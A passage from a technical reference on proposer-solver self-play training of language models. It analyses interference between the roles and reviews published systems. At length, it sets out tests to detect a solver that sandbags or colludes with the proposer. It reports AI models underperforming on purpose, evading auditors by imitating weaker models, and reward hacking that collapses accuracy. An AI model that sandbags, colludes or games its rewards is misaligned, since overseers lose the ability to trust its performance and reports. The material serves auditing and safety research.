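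Each role's update would improve that role's own reward, but the two updates cancel at a point where the solver does worse than it would if trained alone. This happens without any strategy. Treating the proposer's pull on the shared weights as constant is a simplification, because the proposer's gradient changes from batch to batch and would shrink if the proposer had nothing left to learn. In self-play it may not shrink much, because the tasks that give the proposer the most reward keep changing as the solver changes.

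A solver stuck where its updates and the proposer's balance could look as if it were holding back. Pausing the proposer's updates and training the solver alone for a few steps would raise its success rate, as if it had had the ability all along. Interference between the roles could therefore produce one of Jang and colleagues' signs of hidden ability, success after a small change to the weights. It would be less likely to meet their other condition, that the model almost never succeeds. A test that changes only the prompt is more informative here because it leaves the weights unchanged.

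### What happens when only one role trains

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of training their 32-billion-parameter model, which plants and fixes bugs. In the injection-only run, the model learned only from planting bugs, though it still attempted repairs because the proposer's reward depends on them. In the repair-only run, it learned only from repairing a fixed collection of valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs. In the joint run, it learned from both roles. The training length and test tasks were the same as in their reward comparison.

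The joint run did best, repair-only training did less well, and injection-only training degraded performance. Wei and colleagues attribute the last result to the model not learning from repair attempts, but that explains only why a model fails to improve. If the model ends up worse at repairs than when it started, the proposer's updates must have moved it in the wrong direction, meaning g · ∇p is negative. This is plausible for a proposer that mainly deletes code and weakens tests.

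It is harder to interpret why the repair-only run did worse than the joint run, because it had no proposer updates and its bugs also didn't adapt to the solver. Wei and colleagues credit the joint run's evolving supply of tasks, but they also argue that planting bugs teaches useful skills, such as finding which tests pass and breaking a program in a meaningful way. Joint training could therefore have done better because fresh tasks outweighed harmful spillover, or because some of the spillover was helpful when combined with repair practice. A run that trained only on repairs but received fresh bugs from a separate, learning proposer would distinguish these explanations.

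Spillover seems to help in a system where proposing resembles solving. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, which trains one 8-billion-parameter model to turn a story about, say, delivery routes into a mathematical optimisation problem and code that solves it. The proposer writes the story along with the correct mathematics and code. The solver sees only the story and has to reconstruct the rest, so both roles practise writing the same kind of mathematics and code.

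| Roles trained in OPT-Zero | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Proposer only | 69.1 |
| Solver only | 75.1 |
| Both | 81.6 |

For comparison, the released Qwen3-8B model scored 59.9 without further training. OPT-Zero starts from the base version of that model, so the gap between 59.9 and 69.1 is only a rough measure of how much training the proposer helps the solver. The effect of solver training on the proposer is clearer. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the solver, the share of the proposer's problems that came with correct code also rose. That increase could only have come through the shared weights or the examples in the proposer's prompts.

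### One shared model or two

Training only one role changes both the spillover and the supply of tasks. Comparing one shared model with two separate ones comes closer to isolating the spillover, because both roles learn in each case. Two papers make this comparison, with opposite results.

*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to trace an observed fault back to its cause. The proposer starts from a cause and works out its consequences. The solver sees the consequences and reasons back to the cause, while a rule engine checks each step. As in *Language Self-Play*, each role's loss uses only that role's reward, and one update combines the two losses. The proposer earns a bonus when the solver's attempts contradict one another and the rule engine can resolve the contradiction. The solver's errors can therefore raise the proposer's reward, but the solver's own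 reward penalises them.

On 3,942 industrial cases, the shared model got the conclusion and every checkable step right 92.7% of the time. Separately trained roles scored 3.6 points lower. That difference is more than five times what chance variation in the test cases would produce, although the calculation leaves out variation between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues froze the proposer, the score fell by 9.3 points. If the effects add up, learning to propose added about 5.7 points through better tasks and another 3.6 through spillover to the solver.

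The researchers had predicted that sharing weights would help, because the solver must later recognise backwards every causal link that the proposer writes forwards. The forward direction is also easier. Before training, the base model scored 21 to 30 points higher on it, depending on the domain, so the proposer could practise links that were still difficult for the solver.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. In their system, PasoDoble, a proposer is given a passage from a mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. A separate solver, which starts from the same base model, then attempts the question six times. The researchers also trained a single 1.7-billion-parameter model in both roles and compared the two setups by average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

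| Arrangement | After warm-up | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 24.6 | 38.3 | 13.6 |
| One shared model | 26.7 | 35.1 | 8.4 |

The warm-up was a short period of supervised training that taught each model the required formats. The shared model started higher, having learned from both roles' examples, but gained less. Nearly half of the final gap comes from AIME 2025 and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, were almost equal. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a three-point gap in the average suggests. Still, the shared model also scored slightly below the 36.1 reached by a two-model run in which the proposer never learned.

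PasoDoble's proposer may learn less that is useful for solving. An analysis found that it copied 40% to 49% of its questions directly from the passage, and at most of the checkpoints, more than half of the answers could be worked out from the passage with little further reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues tested a trained proposer on the benchmark problems, it averaged 27.8, compared with 39.6 for the solver trained alongside it and 24.6 for the solver's starting point. They suggest that the proposer had come to depend on the passages. A proposer trained without passages did better, averaging 30.8.

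The results from all four systems are consistent with the hypothesis that spillover helps when the two roles need the same skills and hurts when they don't. But the systems also differ in size, subject, reward and the quality of their answer checks, so these results don't confirm the hypothesis.

None of these runs can show whether a model fails on purpose, because their results are scores on outside benchmarks, where a failure earns the proposer nothing. A model that failed strategically would have reason to do so only on attempts that determine the proposer's reward, so its benchmark scores might not drop. Interference, by contrast, can lower scores on any task that uses the affected skill, including very hard tasks where another failure reduces the proposer's reward. Evidence of intent would have to show that failures are concentrated on attempts where failing increases the proposer's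 reward.

### Ways to separate the roles

A builder worried about spillover can alternate updates between the two roles, use two models, or finish training the proposer before training the solver. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) takes the last approach. The table compares these options with joint training.

| Arrangement | Do proposer updates change the solver? | Can the solver's results change the proposer's reward? | Main cost |
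|---|---|---|---|
| One model, joint updates (CoEvo) | Yes | Yes | Possible interference |
| One model, alternating updates (OPT-Zero) | Yes | Indirectly, through size targets | Possible interference |
| Two models (R-Zero, PasoDoble) | No | Yes | A second model to train and store |
| Proposer first, then solver (DARC) | No | No | Tasks don't adapt to the solver |

**Alternating updates.** OPT-Zero updates the proposer first, then uses the new weights to generate and score problems. The solver's training starts from those same weights, so the spillover remains. Alternating makes the spillover easy to measure, because a builder can test the solver immediately before and after the proposer's phase, when nothing else has changed. It also gives the solver the last update, which may repair some of the damage before the model is used. The full run took about 73 hours on four H100 processors, including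 22.9 hours training the proposer and 43.3 training the solver.

If the proposer and solver are two models with separate weights, the gradient of p with respect to the proposer's weights is zero, and so is the spillover. The usual drawback is memory use. Training with Adam often takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a second 8-billion-parameter model adds roughly 128 gigabytes, not counting memory for the text it processes. R-Zero reduces this by training the models alternately, so only one needs its gradients and optimiser data at a time. Another option that uses less memory is to freeze one base model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role.

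PasoDoble can train its two models simultaneously or alternately. In the alternating version, the proposer trains for ten steps against a frozen solver, then the solver trains for five steps on the stored questions. The two versions performed similarly, averaging 38.3 (simultaneous) and 39.6 (alternating) on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 51.2 and 50.3 on a 4-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues attribute R-Zero's early plateau, after about three rounds, to training its models separately. But PasoDoble's alternating version also trains one model at a time, and it kept improving for hundreds of steps, which weakens that explanation. R-Zero's plateau could equally be due to its much longer phases or its use of the solver's majority answer as the label.

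Separate weights don't guarantee sound tasks. PasoDoble has no program to check answers, so the proposer supplies them. A question counts as valid only if the solver agrees with the proposer's answer in more than 20% of attempts. The proposer's answer matched a stronger model's for 73% of the questions that passed this filter and went into training, but for only 31% of those that fell below the threshold. The filter removes many bad answers, but it also discards questions that have correct answers but are very hard for the solver.

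**Proposer first, then solver.** Fan and colleagues argue that any proposer that learns from a changing solver is chasing a moving target. In their toy model, the solver has ability φ, a question has difficulty τ, and the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(φ − τ)))

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's success rate p is one half, which happens when the difficulty τ equals the solver's ability φ. Suppose φ is 0 and the proposer writes questions of difficulty 0.3. The solver succeeds 43% of the time, so the reward favours easier questions and the proposer moves to 0.25. Meanwhile, the solver's ability has risen to 0.5. It would now succeed 55% of the time at the old difficulty and 56% at the new one, so the proposer's update moved the success rate further from one half. The paper's theorem is that this happens whenever the questions' difficulty lies between the solver's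 old and new ability and the proposer takes a small enough step.

The theorem doesn't depend on shared weights, since the two roles have separate parameters in the toy model. It also doesn't prove lasting instability. In the example, the proposer's next step would be in the right direction, so a single reversal causes a delay of one round. Large solver updates between proposer updates make the delay more harmful.

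Fan and colleagues looked for this effect by rerunning R-Zero and testing the solver from each round on the questions from each round. Difficulty did not rise steadily. The fourth proposer's questions were easier for every solver than the third's, and the fifth's were harder again. Solvers averaged about 44% on the questions written for them, with no trend towards 50%. The swings in difficulty are evidence that the loop was unsteady, though they come from one rerun. The 44% average is weaker evidence because a stronger model supplied the correct answers for this analysis, whereas R-Zero rewards its proposer according to how often the solver's answers to the same question agree.

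DARC trains its proposer to write questions from a document at a requested difficulty. Easy, medium and hard correspond to success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. A fixed copy of the base model attempts each question to measure its actual success rate. The proposer's reward is one minus the distance between the actual and requested rates, or −1 if the question isn't grounded in the document. The trained proposer then writes a fixed set of questions, and the solver trains on them from easy to hard. The proposer's training is over by then, so the solver can't affect the proposer's reward by failing.

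This arrangement did not appear to sacrifice performance. The most useful comparison is with SPICE, where one model keeps learning both roles, because Fan and colleagues reran it with the same prompts and documents. DARC's average over nine benchmarks was 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than SPICE's on each of three base models. An 8-billion-parameter solver also averaged 70.9 in mathematics when trained on questions from a 4-billion-parameter proposer, compared with 71.1 when the proposer had 8 billion parameters. A proposer can therefore be useful without adapting to one particular solver, at least over a run of this length.

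DARC's drawbacks are that it depends on outside documents and on answers that may be wrong. A copy of the solver that can see the document supplies the labels by majority vote. On questions where seeing the document made a difference, seeing it helped the 4-billion-parameter model in only 51% of cases overall and 39% when the document was long. The difficulty levels are also relative to the original base model, so a solver that improves enough will find even the "hard" questions easy. Someone would then have to retrain the proposer against a newer solver, which would restore some of the influence that DARC removes.

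### Selection across rounds

A solver's failures can change the tasks it receives later. OPT-Zero's proposer reward favours problems of a target size, which the system sets from recent problems the solver got right between 25% and 75% of the time, so the solve rate affects the reward only indirectly. A solver that failed half of its small problems would lower the target and receive smaller problems later. In CoEvo, tasks move to longer causal chains only after accuracy passes a threshold and disagreement falls, so failures delay the harder tasks.

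The usual update doesn't credit an attempt for benefits that come in later rounds. GRPO gives a failed attempt a negative advantage even if the failure leads to easier tasks later. This would change if training treated many rounds as one long episode and credited earlier attempts with later rewards.

A process that selects among whole models might do so too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) identified this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where the shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. In their basic test, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but improves its situation at the next step. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always take the first. Some did, but adding an outer loop called population-based training could lead agents to choose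 the second. The outer loop trains several agents in parallel and periodically replaces weak performers with copies of stronger ones, so it rewards whatever raised an agent's score over the whole period, including the agent's effect on its own inputs. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in some settings without an outer loop.

In self-play, the corresponding mistake would be to choose checkpoints or training settings by average proposer reward. Suppose two runs write similar tasks under Absolute Zero's rule, and the solver succeeds 90% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The average proposer rewards are then about 0.10 and 0.58. Choosing the run with the higher reward keeps the worse solver, whatever caused its failures. Each run may have credited its roles separately, but the choice between runs depends on everything that affected the proposer's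 reward, so it brings back the pressure of term C.

Choosing one of eight checkpoints supplies at most three bits of information, and the choice is limited to behaviour that training has already produced. Population-based training or an automated search over settings can repeat the choice many times and build on the checkpoints selected each time. SOAR's rule for promoting students already carries a small version of this risk.

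The remedy is to select by accuracy on a fixed set of outside tasks that neither role writes. Krueger and colleagues also tested removing the incentive by rotating learners among several environments, so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it causes. A builder with several self-play runs could do something similar by scoring each run's proposer against solvers from other runs. A solver's failures would then raise another run's score instead of its own run's.

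Even without an outer loop, spillover could produce weak selection among kinds of task. Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time on two kinds of task, and practice at writing them lowers that to 50% for one kind and raises it to 70% for the other. The expected proposer rewards become about 0.50 and 0.30, so the proposer shifts towards the kind whose writing harms the solver. Subtracting an average reward doesn't remove this effect, because the two kinds now earn different rewards. The solver also practises the favoured tasks, so the shift lasts only while writing them harms the solver faster than solving them helps. In a log, the effect would look like a skill that is unusually slow to learn.

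### A motive the training did not create

Earlier training may also give a model a reason to fail before self-play begins. Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that models prepared by researchers to underperform strategically could keep doing so during later reinforcement learning, and so resist acquiring a skill. This isn't evidence of collusion between roles, because no proposer earned a reward from the failures and the models' motive didn't come from the training they resisted.

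In self-play, such a model could also avoid a skill by never proposing tasks that need it. Failing a task lowers the solver's reward, but neither role's reward would penalise this omission as long as the other tasks were suitably difficult. Using two models offers little protection if both start from the same base, since both may inherit the motive. Requiring a minimum share of tasks on each important skill would prevent the omission, though the model could still fail those tasks.

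## How to test a running system

Reading a solver's transcripts is a poor way to find out whether it fails on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless their input contained a hidden trigger, and a second team had to find those two. The second team read transcripts and tried many prompts, but it cleared one of the sandbagging models and suspected all three models that weren't sandbagging. The model it cleared had learned to copy the outputs of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked like that model's.

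The tests below instead change one thing at a time and measure the effect. The easiest to run come first. Most need a comparison with other tasks or models, because such changes also affect honest models.

### Change only the proposer's reward

An auditor can trace each reward through the code, from the line that computes it to the line where it multiplies a token's log-probability, noting the mask and the baseline. To check this reading, the auditor can save one batch with its attempts, rewards and weights, shuffle the proposer's rewards among the proposals, and recompute the solver's advantages. Under own-role credit the advantages should stay the same, so any change means the proposer's reward is reaching the solver's tokens.

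Shuffling the proposer's rewards works better than doubling them because it doesn't change the batch's average or spread. REINFORCE++, the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues adapted for Absolute Zero, normalises all rewards in a batch together, so doubling the proposer's rewards would shift every solver advantage even without pooled credit.

The experiment can also miss a fault, because pooled credit on the solver's side may not show up in GRPO's advantages, as described earlier. The auditor should therefore compare the solver's raw rewards too.

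Next, the auditor compares the solver's part of the gradient before any clipping, because clipping makes that part depend slightly on the proposer's gradient. Absolute Zero limits the length of the whole gradient to 1.0. If the solver's gradient has length 4 and the proposer's has length 3, at right angles to it, the total is 5 and clipping shrinks the solver's part to 0.8. If the proposer's gradient doubles, the total is 7.2 and the solver's part shrinks to 0.55. The solver then takes a smaller step in the same direction, which is harmless. (Calculations and invented figures in this section are this reference's own.) Some graphics processors also add numbers in a varying order, so it helps to run the unshuffled batch twice and see how much the results differ without shuffling.

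If this test finds pooled credit, the builder should fix that before running any other tests, because pooled credit could explain almost any result they produce. A clean result rules out only this cause, and only for the configuration tested. The solver could still have a motive from earlier training.

### Compare the proposer's tasks with outside tasks

Outside benchmarks already exist for two of Absolute Zero's three task types. CruxEval tests whether a model can predict a program's output or find an input that produces a given output, and LiveCodeBench-Execution tests only output prediction. Zhao and colleagues track scores on both benchmarks during training.

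The comparison is only valid if the two sets of tasks are equally hard. The auditor can't use the audited solver's success rate to measure difficulty, because the test is meant to check whether that rate is reliable. Instead, the auditor runs a reference model on both sets, keeps tasks on which its solve rates match, and then runs the audited solver on those tasks. If the solver scores much lower on the proposer's tasks, that would be consistent with deliberate failure, while a much higher score would be consistent with hints from the proposer.

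The solver may also score lower than the reference model for an innocent reason, which should be common. The proposer gets more reward for tasks that this particular solver tends to fail, so training pushes it toward the solver's weak spots. If the solver mishandles negative list indices and the reference model doesn't, this gap will appear without any collusion or deliberate failure.

Faulty answers are another cause. Absolute Zero's published check for stable outputs calls the function twice within one Python process. By default, Python picks a random seed for hashing text when a process starts, so a program that turns a set of words into a list can pass this check and still return a different order in the next process. No solver can reliably predict that output. When *Survive or Collapse* switched off its gate, programs of this kind filled the training pool, along with others whose outputs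 depended on side effects or how decimals are displayed. Rerunning each task in several fresh processes would catch many of them.

A higher score may just reflect practice, as the solver has trained on hundreds of batches in its proposer's style.

Good scores on outside tasks don't rule out a problem either, because they can stay high after the problem starts. In some runs in *Survive or Collapse*, the solver earned its reward for agreeing with itself. Letting in 5% of the tasks that failed the gate was enough to make that reward diverge from true accuracy, but accuracy on outside tasks didn't drop until a much larger share was let in.

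### Give the tasks to another solver

A separately trained solver of similar ability shouldn't be able to read a private code as well as the audited solver does, and it has no incentive to fail deliberately. The table gives invented solve rates for two solvers that both score 0.50 on outside tasks.

| Situation | Audited solver on the proposer's tasks | Other solver on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
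| Healthy loop | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hint in plain words | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hint in a private code | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Deliberate failure | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Proposer targets the audited solver's weak spots | 0.40 | 0.55 |

This test can't detect a plain hint, because both solvers can read it. A private code produces a clear gap between the solvers' results, but familiarity with the proposer's style would produce a smaller gap in the same direction. Renaming variables, as described below, helps to distinguish these two causes.

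Deliberate failure and targeting a real weakness differ only in degree here. To tell them apart, the auditor can look for a skill that the failed tasks share and write new outside tasks that need it. A solver that is really weak at, for example, negative indices will fail those too, but one that fails only to raise the proposer's reward has no incentive to, since outside tasks don't affect that reward.

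The auditor should choose the other solver by measured ability, not size. One honest model in the auditing game was a small model with inert layers added to make it look larger. Taylor and colleagues report that the detecting team expected more of it and mistook its ordinary errors for sandbagging. A gap on a single kind of task is also weak evidence of sandbagging. In the same game, the small reference model was better at tic-tac-toe than some much larger models that weren't sandbagging.

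Matching on outside tasks assumes that the audited solver performs as well as it can on them. If it underperforms everywhere, the auditor will pick a partner that is too weak and the gap will shrink.

### Reword the tasks

This test checks for hints in a task's wording. The auditor removes comments, gives variables neutral names or paraphrases the proposer's message, one edit at a time, and measures the change in solve rate. For code, the auditor can run the edited program to confirm that it still returns the same output. Paraphrases need more care because a model that rewrites a message can drop a condition or add an explanation.

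Here is an example with invented numbers. An auditor samples 300 deduction tasks and the solver makes one attempt at each. It solves 120, a rate of 0.40. The auditor strips the comments, the solver makes one new attempt at each task, and it solves 75, a rate of 0.25. If the two sets of attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 300 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 300) ≈ 0.038

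The drop of 0.15 is about four standard errors, far more than chance would usually produce.

Because the tasks are the same both times, the auditor can also count only those whose result changed. Suppose 60 went from solved to unsolved and 15 went the other way. McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to confirm that a password raised a model's score, gives (60 − 15) / √(60 + 15) ≈ 5.2. Near-copies among the tasks would lower both figures. If the 300 tasks were 60 tasks in five versions each, and all five versions of each task gave the same result, the drop would be only about 1.8 standard errors.

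So the solver depends on the comments, but it may still be learning the skill, so this dependence alone doesn't show collusion. A comment such as "skip the even numbers" explains the code, which helps people read it too. Programs stripped of comments may also look unlike anything the solver trained on.

The obvious control is to strip comments from programs that people wrote. Suppose that lowers the solve rate from 0.42 to 0.36, again on 300 tasks. Stripping the proposer's comments then lowers the solve rate by 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 more than stripping human ones does. The standard error of that difference is about 0.055, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. An auditor would need about 870 tasks in each set, rather than 300, to detect a difference of this size 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold.

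The averages also leave open whether the comments paid. Under Absolute Zero's rule with eight attempts, two quite different situations fit them:

- Every task has a success probability of 0.40 with comments and 0.25 without. The comments lower the proposer's expected reward from 0.65 to 0.58, so it would do better to leave them out.
- Comments raise the probability from 0 to 0.25 on 60% of the tasks, and the other 40% stay at 0.625. The proposer's expected reward on the first group rises from 0 to 0.65.

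One attempt per task isn't enough to tell these apart. Eight attempts with comments and eight without would work much better. Even in the second situation the comments might be good teaching, which can be checked by tracking the solve rate on uncommented outside programs during training. If that rate rises, the solver is learning the skill, but if only the rate on the proposer's commented programs rises, the solver is probably learning to use the comments.

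Rewording can also expose deliberate failure. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small Llama model instructed to underperform on multiple-choice questions. It did so largely by favouring certain positions, and more than half of its answers were E or F. Shuffling the options shows whether a model is favouring a position or is mistaken about the answer. For code tasks, an auditor could check whether the solver's wrong answers stay the same when the input changes. The paper adds that a more sophisticated model could imitate the spread of answers an honest model would give.

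### Change what the attempt counts for

Strategic failure should appear only in attempts that set the proposer's reward. To test for it, an auditor can run new attempts at the same tasks, from one fixed checkpoint, through both the scoring code and the training code, and compare the results. If both paths use the same prompt, settings and tools, the model cannot tell them apart, so any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the code.

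The test must compare new scored attempts with new unscored ones. Suppose the auditor instead picks the tasks that earned the proposer most, those with one success in eight attempts, and compares their logged success rate of 0.125 with the rate on new unscored attempts. If true success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the new rate will average 0.20. The solver would seem to try harder when it isn't being scored, but only because the auditor picked tasks on which it had been unlucky.

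When the contexts look alike, an auditor can add a cue. In one experiment, *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model harmless data-analysis questions and told it that a high score would count as evidence that it could sabotage research, and would lead to training that removed this ability. It also told the model that it had already answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer would put it over the limit. A drop in accuracy under such a prompt shows that a model is willing to sandbag when it believes the claim, but not that any particular low score in the past was sandbagging. For self-play, the auditor could add a sentence saying that the proposer's reward depends on how often these attempts fail.

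Almost any added text can change a score, though. The detecting team in the auditing game tried prompts that included Bible verses, and some apparently irrelevant prompts raised honest models' scores as much as prompts seriously meant to draw out hidden ability. Different honest models responded to different prompts. An auditor should therefore also test several neutral sentences about as long as the scoring cue, and treat the cue's effect as meaningful only if it falls well outside the range of their effects.

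Asking the solver directly whether it is failing on purpose is an even weaker test. In *Did you lie?* (2026), some ordinary models falsely agreed that their developers had trained them to underperform on evaluations, while others correctly denied it throughout.

If the solver performs the same across contexts, that is some evidence against strategic failure but little evidence against unplanned failure. A solver that pooled credit has trained to fail on certain tasks would fail on them with or without a cue.

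### Train briefly on correct solutions

A solver should need much less practice to show a skill it already has than to learn that skill from nothing. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) showed this in models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, recovered less, no matter how many there were.

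For a self-play solver the steps are:

1. Copy the weights, so that the test doesn't affect the running system.
2. Have a trusted model write a few full solutions to tasks of the suspect type, and check the answers by running the code. Remove comments or other hints first, or the training may teach the solver to use them.
3. Train the copy on one solution, then on four, then on sixteen, and measure its solve rate on different tasks each time.
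4. Do the same with an honest model that starts at the same solve rate, such as a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint that passed the other tests.

The last step provides a baseline for judging what is "too fast". A jump from 0.25 to 0.70 after one solution would be striking if the comparison model reached only 0.32, but not if it reached 0.65.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration restored every sandbagging model in their game to full performance. It was the most effective detection method the team tried, but it also raised the scores of some honest models. The team still misjudged more models than it judged correctly, partly because it didn't have time to train on every kind of task. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. An auditor should avoid test tasks so similar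 to the training demonstrations that a model can solve them by copying.

The team also trained for many passes and kept the one with the largest gain, which favours lucky results. If ten passes had no real effect and each was scored on 100 questions with a solve rate near one half, the best score would be about 0.08 above the average, assuming independent errors. Choosing the pass on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

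A fast gain can have innocent causes in self-play as well. The solver may know the answer but format it badly, so the auditor should count format errors separately. The interference between roles described earlier could also produce a fast gain.

A solver that improves only slowly under training may still be holding back. One model in the auditing game held back only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its hacking performance, so training a solver on solutions to deduction tasks can't show that it is honest on abduction tasks. The training should also be supervised, because the models that Jang and colleagues built to resist reinforcement learning quickly recovered the hidden ability when trained on ordinary worked examples. Researchers taught all of these models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that does so for its own reasons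 might be harder to restore.

Methods that look inside the network may help where good solutions are scarce, but the evidence is mixed:

- **Adding noise to the weights.** In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), small random changes raised the score of a password-locked model and left the unlocked version's score alone. Jang and colleagues could also detect their models this way. Taylor and colleagues found it unreliable, because noise often improved models that weren't sandbagging.
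- **Probes.** These are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They picked out one sandbagging model in the auditing game, but a harmless habit of using double negatives also set them off.
- **Steering the activations.** *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that compares activations when a model is honest and when it sandbags, using about 40 pairs. A self-play auditor would first need a context in which the solver performs honestly, which the previous test might supply.

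A builder may not need to determine whether the solver is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging, because they found this easier than detecting it. In self-play, this would mean mixing some verified solutions into the solver's training regardless of the test results.

### A positive control

If all these tests find no fault, either the system is sound or the tests don't work. A builder can check the tests by deliberately training a small model to have the fault and seeing whether they detect it. The same experiment would check the gradient argument, which so far is mostly algebra.

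*Survive or Collapse* contains a suitable test bed, a miniature language with 15 operators and two integer variables, in which every expression evaluates to a single integer. It has no ambiguous outputs, so they can't be the cause of a failure. Four choices in the design matter:

- **Keep the tasks easy.** The builder caps the length of expressions and trains the solver until it succeeds about 85% of the time. Without a cap, the proposer could reach its best solve rate with harder tasks, and the solver would never need to fail.
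- **Score and train on the same eight attempts.** Otherwise the proposer's reward has no solver tokens from that task to act on.
- **Subtract a batch average, not a group average.** Under GRPO, the experiment would wrongly suggest that pooling is safe.
- **Use Absolute Zero's proposer reward and a plain 0 or 1 for the solver.** Penalties for wrong answers would move the predicted solve rates.

The predictions in the table follow from the totals worked out earlier for pooled credit, where λ is the weight on the solver's reward.

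| Credit | Weights | Predicted solve rate on the easy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, λ = 0.5 | Shared | Falls towards 0.33 |
| Own-role | Shared | Rises towards 1, perhaps held back or helped by spillover |
| Own-role | Separate | Rises towards 1 |
| Pooled, λ = 0.5 | Separate | Falls towards 0.33 |
| Pooled, λ = 2 | Shared | Rises towards 1 |

The fourth arm, with pooled credit and separate weights, is the most informative. If the argument is right, a solver with its own weights will still learn to fail when its tokens receive the proposer's reward, so separating the models would not fix a fault in how credit is assigned. If only the shared model learns to fail, the argument has missed some effect of sharing weights. The last arm tests whether the solver is responding to the size of the rewards, rather than failing because pooling broke the training.

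A few runs per arm should be enough to detect a gap between 0.33 and nearly 1. Measuring spillover, the difference between the two own-role arms, takes many more runs. If final solve rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 35 runs per arm.

If the solver's success rate doesn't fall in the pooled arm, the builder should first repeat the shuffling test on that arm to check that pooling is on, and then train for longer. If the solver still succeeds nearly every time, that would be evidence against the argument.

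The auditor can then run the other tests on all five arms without knowing which is which. Another solver that started with similar ability should do better than the failing solvers on the easy tasks. The gradient argument predicts that those solvers will fail but not whether they keep the skill, so it is unclear whether brief training would quickly restore their performance. Comparing scoring and non-scoring contexts should show no difference, because no arm gives the solver an incentive to treat them differently. Checking that this comparison can detect a difference requires one more model, trained with a visible scoring marker in some prompts and pooled credit only on those attempts. *Reference-Grafting* used GRPO to train a similar model that sandbags only when an evaluation cue is present.

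The rewording test needs its own control because none of the arms contains a known hint. The builder can name a variable `a` when the answer is even and `b` when it is odd, and train a solver on those tasks until it relies on the names. Swapping the names should then lower that solver's success rate and leave an outside solver's rate roughly unchanged.

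## What published systems have shown

Searches up to October 2026 found no report of a solver learning to fail for the proposer's benefit, or of the two roles using a private code. Researchers have seen hints in plain text, such as the comments and global variables in Absolute Zero's programs, but no one has shown that the proposer's reward taught the model to write them. Proposers have also gamed their rewards without the solver's help, as with the near-copied theorems in *CompassPlay*. The models that Jang and colleagues prepared to underperform failed strategically, but no proposer benefited. The closest case to collusion is a set of runs in *Survive or Collapse*, in which both roles could earn almost their full reward while the model lost nearly all its accuracy.

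### High rewards at near-zero accuracy

The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model in both roles. The proposer wrote a Python function with an input, and the solver predicted what the function would print. The researchers varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It was either 1 for a correct answer, or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong.
- **The proposer's reward.** This was always one minus the solve rate over eight fresh attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it matched either Python's output or the output that the proposer had claimed.
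- **The gate.** When it was on, it admitted a program only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. When it was off, every response that the system could parse went into the training pool.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, first on Python and then on a small artificial language.

| Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
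|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python or interpreter | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python or interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python or interpreter | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Python or interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
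| Model before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

All three Python runs with the gate on learned, including the one in which neither role's reward used the true output. Scores fell to almost zero in all four runs with the gate off, and scores on two other kinds of task, predicting inputs and writing code, also collapsed.

Rewarding agreement, like using R-Zero's majority labels, can train a solver to stop giving a correct answer. Suppose the right answer is 20, and of 16 attempts, five give 20, eight give 18 and three give a different answer each. If each attempt's reward is the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer, the rewards are 0.31, 0.50 and 0.06, with an average of 0.36 across the 16 attempts. The correct attempts have an advantage of about −0.28, and the attempts that gave 18 have an advantage of about +0.85. Training makes 18 more likely until every attempt gives it. All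 the rewards are then 1 and all the advantages are 0, so the reward no longer changes the solver's answer. (Examples and calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

In both agreement runs without the gate, the difference between this agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The solver was therefore earning nearly the maximum reward for answers that were nearly all wrong.

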